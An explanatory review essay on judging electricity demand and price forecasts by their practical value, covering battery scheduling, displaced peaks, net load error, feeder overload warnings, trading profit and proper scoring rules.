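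Merging therefore helps most when the ordinary forecast understates peaks. Gilbert and colleagues report CRPS gains above 10 per cent in peak hours, mainly for single homes and feeders, but the gain for single homes was 6 per cent in the half-hours when the peak actually occurred. The merged forecast is still a set of marginal distributions, so it does not provide whole-evening scenarios for scheduling a battery.

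Models that generate complete paths can provide those evenings. PathFM, by Yao and colleagues, uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns to move from random noise to a real path. Sampling normally takes tens of runs of the network, so they trained a second version to do it in one or two. This saved enough computation for them to add the fair CRPS of eight sampled paths to the loss in the last stage of training. During that stage, the fast version also kept learning from the original, which should help preserve the links between time steps that the CRPS ignores. The fast version generates 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on a single GPU.

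Yao and colleagues also tested the method on 135 chaotic systems, whose equations are fixed but whose paths soon become unpredictable. They continued each path for 4,096 steps and compared its mix of frequencies with that of the real path. The error was 0.061 for the full version of PathFM and 0.066 for the fast version, against 0.269 for Chronos-2, a leading model that forecasts quantiles for each step. On one well-known system, the Chronos-2 path lost its variation within 256 steps, while PathFM's kept fluctuating. These results may not carry over to household demand, which depends on people's habits.

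A generative model captures links only between quantities it samples together. *FaCoDiff* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model, had the best variogram score on eight of nine datasets because it models how different variables move together. But given the past, it samples each future time step independently. If we applied it to the household's four slots, about a third of the evenings it sampled would have no peak, even if its distribution for each slot were perfect.

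Forecasters can also add the links after training. Choi and colleagues improved the variogram score over time by estimating persistence from past data. They found that they could get much of the same improvement by assuming strong persistence, meaning that a high value tends to follow a high value. This assumption would be wrong for the household, where a peak in one slot rules out a peak in the next.

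Another method they tested arranges the forecast values in the order found in past data. For the household, four past evenings with peaks in four different slots would be enough to recover the one-peak ensemble exactly. On their 14 forecasting tasks, this method improved the temporal variogram score by 18 to 20 per cent, slightly less than the estimated persistence did.

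## When is a displaced forecast still useful?

A forecast with its peak in the wrong slot can be worthless for one decision and as good as a perfect forecast for another. Suppose the household has a 1 kWh battery, which can supply 2 kW for one half-hour slot, and the owner must set the discharge times before the evening starts. If the forecast puts the peak in the right slot, the battery cuts peak grid demand from 4 kW to 2 kW. If it puts the peak in the wrong slot, the battery discharges while the house needs nothing, and the grid still has to supply 4 kW. An owner who has no idea of the slot can discharge 0.5 kW in every slot, which lowers the peak to 3.5 kW every evening.

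A flat 1 kW forecast would lead the owner to spread the energy in this way, so it gives a better result on an evening when the sharp forecast is wrong, and the penalty for displacement is deserved. An electrician sizing the household's connection needs only the highest demand, which the displaced forecast gets exactly right.

| Forecast | Peak left after the battery | Connection it suggests | Energy it suggests for the evening |
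|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kW in the right slot | 2 kW | 4 kW | 2 kWh |
| 4 kW in a wrong slot | 4 kW | 4 kW | 2 kWh |
| 1 kW throughout | 3.5 kW | 1 kW | 2 kWh |
| Zero throughout | 4 kW | 0 kW | 0 kWh |

The battery owner's losses also differ in size from the usual errors. If $p_i$ is the chance that the peak falls in slot $i$ and $b_i$ is the planned discharge there, the average peak left over is

$$4-\sum_i p_ib_i .$$

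The best plan under this formula puts all the energy in the most likely slot. It beats spreading the energy evenly whenever the forecaster is right on more than one evening in four. A forecaster who is right on six evenings in ten lowers the average peak to 2.8 kW. Under squared error, the same forecaster scored worse than a flat 1 kW forecast.

The way the owner pays for electricity can reverse this result. The average peak matters if the grid company charges for each day's peak, but households in Norway usually pay a charge based on the average of their three highest daily peaks. Over a month of 30 evenings, a forecaster who is right nine times in ten would average 3.58 kW on that measure, slightly worse than the 3.5 kW from spreading, because three misses in a month are enough to cancel the whole benefit.

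### Forecasts judged by what a battery achieves

Haben and colleagues had suggested choosing the permitted shift in their adjusted p-norm error by how much it benefits a battery. Voss (2020), in *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting*, tested this idea on 100 Irish households. The forecasts came from similar past periods, as in the later study by McClone and colleagues. Voss measured similarity either by Euclidean distance or by a distance that lets values shift up to a set limit, then fed the forecasts into a simulated home energy system with three possible aims.

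When the aim was to reduce peak load, the best shift limit lowered the peak by over 22.5 per cent on average compared with Euclidean distance, but there was no significant gain when the aim was to cut costs or use more of the home's own energy. The best limit also depended on the aim, so no single limit suited every user of the same forecasts. An owner who had to fix the limit in advance might reduce the peak by less.

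Houben, Ajanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Net Load Error*, turned a battery simulation into an error measure, and gave the double penalty as one of their reasons. The calculation has four steps:

1. At each time step, an optimizer takes the demand forecast and plans the battery's charging so that the highest demand on the grid over the forecast period is as low as possible. A term for the value of stored energy stops it from emptying the battery at the end.
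2. The simulation carries out only the first step of the plan, applies it to the real demand and updates the battery's charge. It then repeats the planning at the next time step.
3. At the end of each day, the household or grid operator pays a charge proportional to that day's highest net demand.
4. The simulation runs again with perfect forecasts, and the difference in cost is the net load error.

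For the household with the small battery and a charge of €1 per kilowatt, a plan fixed at the start of the evening gives a net load error of €2 for a forecast with a displaced peak, €2 for a zero forecast and €1.50 for a flat 1 kW forecast. The displaced forecast is no longer worse than the zero forecast because the owner misses the same 2 kW reduction with either one.

*What Is a Good Load Forecast?* (2024) applied the net load error to 15 sets of hourly demand data covering five sizes of consumer, comparing methods based on decision trees with neural networks. The tree-based methods had lower ordinary errors, such as root mean square error, on most of the datasets. The neural networks' forecasts were more erratic and often too high, but they had taller peaks, and by net load error they could do better than the trees at reducing peaks. When a forecast underestimates a peak, the battery holds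 back too little energy for it, which directly raises the bill.

The two rankings sometimes agreed. The neural networks beat the trees on net load error at longer forecast horizons, where they also overtook them on ordinary error. Houben (2025), in *An Economic Evaluation of Supervised Learning for Short-term Forecasting and Control*, therefore cautiously concludes that trees are often more accurate on average, but neural networks can be more effective for cutting peaks.

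Some errors that ordinary scores penalize are also harmless when a forecast is used to schedule a battery. *Forecasting for Battery Storage* (2021) describes an entry in a British competition that year to schedule a 6 MWh battery near Plymouth, which had to discharge over 11 half-hours each evening to reduce the peak at a substation. The paper shows that the discharge plan is optimal whenever the forecast is wrong by the same amount in all 11 half-hours. The best plan levels off the forecast demand, and with a constant error the real demand is still level, only higher or lower than forecast. A forecast that was 0.5 MW too low throughout the evening therefore cut the peak more than one with a smaller root mean square error but the wrong shape.

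The entry fitted its forecasts by minimizing a sum of two errors. The main one compares each half-hour's demand with the demand at six o'clock, so it ignores a constant error. The other is an ordinary squared error with a tenth of the weight, which keeps the forecasts realistic. The variogram score also ignores constant errors, which counted against it as a general score but would suit this battery. The entry came second of 55 teams with little more than a weighted average of the previous six weeks and a temperature correction. The competition also rewarded charging from solar power, and the third-placed team had minimized standard error measures, so the result is modest evidence for the special one. A peak forecast at the wrong time changes the shape of the forecast, so neither error makes any allowance for displacement.

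### Overload warnings on 200 cables

Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, asked whether forecasts would warn a German grid operator of overloads. They forecast the load on 200 low-voltage feeders, which serve about 36 homes on average, in 15-minute steps for four days ahead. Three of the nine models were foundation models, which are pretrained on many kinds of time series and need no training on data from the feeders.

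A fuse blows only if an overload lasts long enough to melt it. Kaas and colleagues therefore averaged the forecast and the real load over a rolling hour and checked whether each average exceeded a threshold. Precision is the share of forecast crossings that happened, and recall is the share of real crossings that the forecast predicted. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

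If the load stays above the threshold for a time $L$ and the forecast places the same event late by $d$, precision, recall and the F1 score all equal $1-d/L$. A forecast that places a two-hour overload half an hour late scores 0.75. A flat forecast below the threshold misses the overload and scores 0. A forecast with a displaced event therefore never gets a worse F1 score than one with no event, and the same is true of the fractions skill score.

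The table shows five of the nine models. Pinball loss is a proper score for quantiles, here the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles, and lower is better. Coverage is the share of real values that fell between these two quantiles, and it should be 90 per cent. The last column gives the F1 score when the operator uses the upper quantile instead of the point forecast.

| Model | Mean absolute error (kW) | F1, point forecast | Pinball loss (kW) | Coverage | F1, upper quantile |
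|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 3.84 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Chronos-Bolt (foundation model) | 4.11 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 62% | 0.67 |
| Decision trees with recent load | 4.18 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% | 0.60 |
| Simple neural network | 4.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 92% | 0.50 |
| Same weekday, past four weeks | 5.32 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 58% | 0.63 |

For point forecasts, the two rankings broadly agreed, and Chronos-2 came first on both. The simple neural network had a smaller error than the four-week average but gave worse warnings, catching 48 per cent of the real crossings compared with the average's 66 per cent. This is probably partly because Kaas and colleagues set the network to forecast the median, which is lower than the mean for skewed demand.

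The results also include crossings in the other direction, when solar panels push power back into the grid. Across all nine models, the rank correlation (1 if two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated) between mean absolute error and F1 score was 0.73 for demand peaks and 0.98 for solar peaks. The sun largely fixes the timing of solar peaks, whereas people's habits make demand peaks irregular, so ranking models by error matched ranking them by usefulness less closely where timing was harder to predict.

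For the upper quantile, the rank correlation between pinball loss and F1 was −0.23. The four-week method had the worst pinball loss and the second-best F1 score. A calibrated 95 per cent quantile is high by design, so it often crosses the threshold and raises many false alarms. Chronos-2 caught 98 per cent of the real crossings this way, but only 38 per cent of its alarms were correct. Overconfident models, whose quantiles were too low, raised fewer false alarms and so got better F1 scores.

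An operator who acts on a 5 per cent chance of overload must think an overload about 20 times as expensive as a precaution. The F1 score is the wrong measure for that operator because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though Kaas and colleagues note that users can weight precision and recall differently. The overload threshold was only 40 per cent of each feeder's largest load, because real overloads were too rare to test. Demand was above it for nearly four hours a day on average, so the results mostly concern ordinary busy hours.

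### Price forecasts and trading profit

Electricity traders can measure a forecast's value in money. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, simulated a 10 MWh battery that buys power in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones on the German market. They compared seven models on prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023.

When the simulated trader maximized expected profit, the models with the best CRPS and energy score also earned the most. They still mistimed the cheapest and most expensive hours by a combined 5.3 hours on average, compared with 11.1 hours for random draws from past days. A trader loses little by selling an hour late if the price is still nearly as high then. In the household example, however, the next slot is empty, so a near miss gains nothing.

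Energy score and profit no longer ranked the models the same way when the trader also wanted protection against bad days and so maximized the average result of the worst outcomes. At the two more cautious settings, a model that resampled its own past errors earned the most, even though its energy score was 79, against 63 for the best-scoring model (lower is better). Its returns fell below its predicted bad-day level about 20 percentage points more often than predicted. The extra profit therefore came with risks the trader had wanted to avoid, and Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is unsuitable for ranking forecasts in this case.

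Chen and colleagues' neural network had earned slightly more than a method with a better energy score. They also tried training on the trading decision, by adding to the energy score the squared number of intervals between the forecast's best selling time and the actual one. Profit did not rise under the original rule of selling in the interval that was best in most forecast paths. It did rise under a rule based on the upper edge of a band of forecast paths, when the band held between a quarter and three-quarters of the paths.

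Storage can make a forecast's error a better guide to its value. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, used forecasts of water demand and electricity prices to schedule the pumps of a German water supplier with a storage tank. Better forecasts generally led to better schedules, and water demand mattered more than price. The best schedule cost up to 9 per cent less than one that ignored prices.

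A water tank's level depends on the total water used so far. If a forecast places a burst of demand an hour too late, the predicted level is wrong for that hour and then right again, so the error lasts as long as the displacement. A transport score measures this error because, for a time series, it compares cumulative totals.

### Can users or forecasters game a value measure?

One objection to value measures is that each applies to only one user. The operator of a battery that can charge or discharge fully in one hour needs to know only the cheapest and most expensive hours of the day. Hirsch and Ziel constructed forecasts that were badly wrong in all the other hours and still earned the full profit with such a battery. With a two-hour or four-hour battery, the same forecasts did very poorly. In the household example, an owner who wants the lowest average peak makes the same plan whether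 the forecast gives the most likely slot a 26 per cent chance or a 100 per cent chance, so both forecasts give the same result. Under a different tariff, their results could differ.

The other objection is that a forecaster can sometimes do better by reporting false probabilities. Many studies of electricity prices use a trading rule that places a price limit on each order. With a cautious setting, for example, the trader buys and sells only if the buying price is below the forecast's 75 per cent quantile and the selling price is above its 25 per cent quantile.

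Suppose power costs €50 on average in the cheap hour and €100 in the expensive one, each with a standard deviation of €10, and the two prices are independent. An honest forecast leads to a trade on 56 per cent of days and earns about €58 on each of those days on average, or €33 over all days. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the uncertainty sets limits so loose that the trade always goes through, and earns €50 a day on average. Hirsch and Ziel proved that such rules can reward exaggeration, and found the same effect in simulations with these prices. With a smaller price gap and more volatile prices, exaggeration could lower profits instead.

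The fault here lies in the trading rule. Let $L(a,y)$ be the user's loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a_P$ be the action with the lowest expected loss under forecast $P$. If outcomes really follow $Q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,L(a_Q,Y)\le\mathbb{E}_Q\,L(a_P,Y),$$

because $a_Q$ is by definition the best action under $Q$. The loss from acting optimally on a forecast is therefore a proper score, and lying cannot improve it on average. It is usually not strictly proper, since many forecasts lead to the same action. The limit orders and the alarms based on a 95 per cent quantile fall outside this result because the action was not the best one for the loss that the study then measured. Nor does it cover the cautious trader, whose aim was not an average over days.

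Hirsch and Ziel recommend judging forecasts by proper scores, decision quality and profits together. If the same model does best on all three, the evidence for it is strong.

### Taking the tolerance from the user

A general score can still reflect a user's needs if its tolerance for timing errors matches how far that user can adapt. The 1 kWh battery covers a single slot, so its owner has no use for a forecast that is one slot out. A 3 kWh battery could supply 2 kW in the forecast slot and in the slots on either side. It would cut the peak to 2 kW as long as the forecast was at most one slot out, so a forecast one slot out would be as useful as one with the right timing. A 4 kWh battery could cover the whole evening, so the timing would not matter.

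A fair score for the owner of the 3 kWh battery is the CRPS of the highest demand in overlapping windows of three slots. Under this score, which is still proper, a forecast that puts the peak one slot off does better than a zero forecast, and one that puts it two slots off does worse. The choice of window depends on the battery's size and would be a guess without it.

The same reasoning applies to errors in location. If heavy rain falls 20 km from the forecast position but still inside the county, the forecast is just as useful to a fire service that can send pumps anywhere in the county, but useless to a farmer deciding whether to cover one field. The fire service should judge a rain forecast by the county's heaviest fall, and the farmer by the rain at that field.

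Users can often tolerate more timing error in one direction than the other, as Haben and colleagues argued for batteries that must be charged before the peak. A battery that responds to the household's meter could discharge whenever demand exceeds 2 kW, so only a forecast that is too late would do harm. *Using Load Forecasting to Control Domestic Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2020) describes how a battery can be empty during a peak because the forecast missed the peak and the battery has just discharged to take advantage of a high electricity price. Windows that extend equally far in both directions would be too lenient towards late forecasts for the owner of a battery that must be charged before the peak.

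A larger battery can absorb a longer timing error, but its owner also relies on the forecast for more of the savings, so more flexibility does not always reduce the cost of forecast errors. In a simulated Austrian energy community, Houben found that forecast errors took away more of the achievable savings in systems with greater flexibility and under tariffs that charge for peaks.
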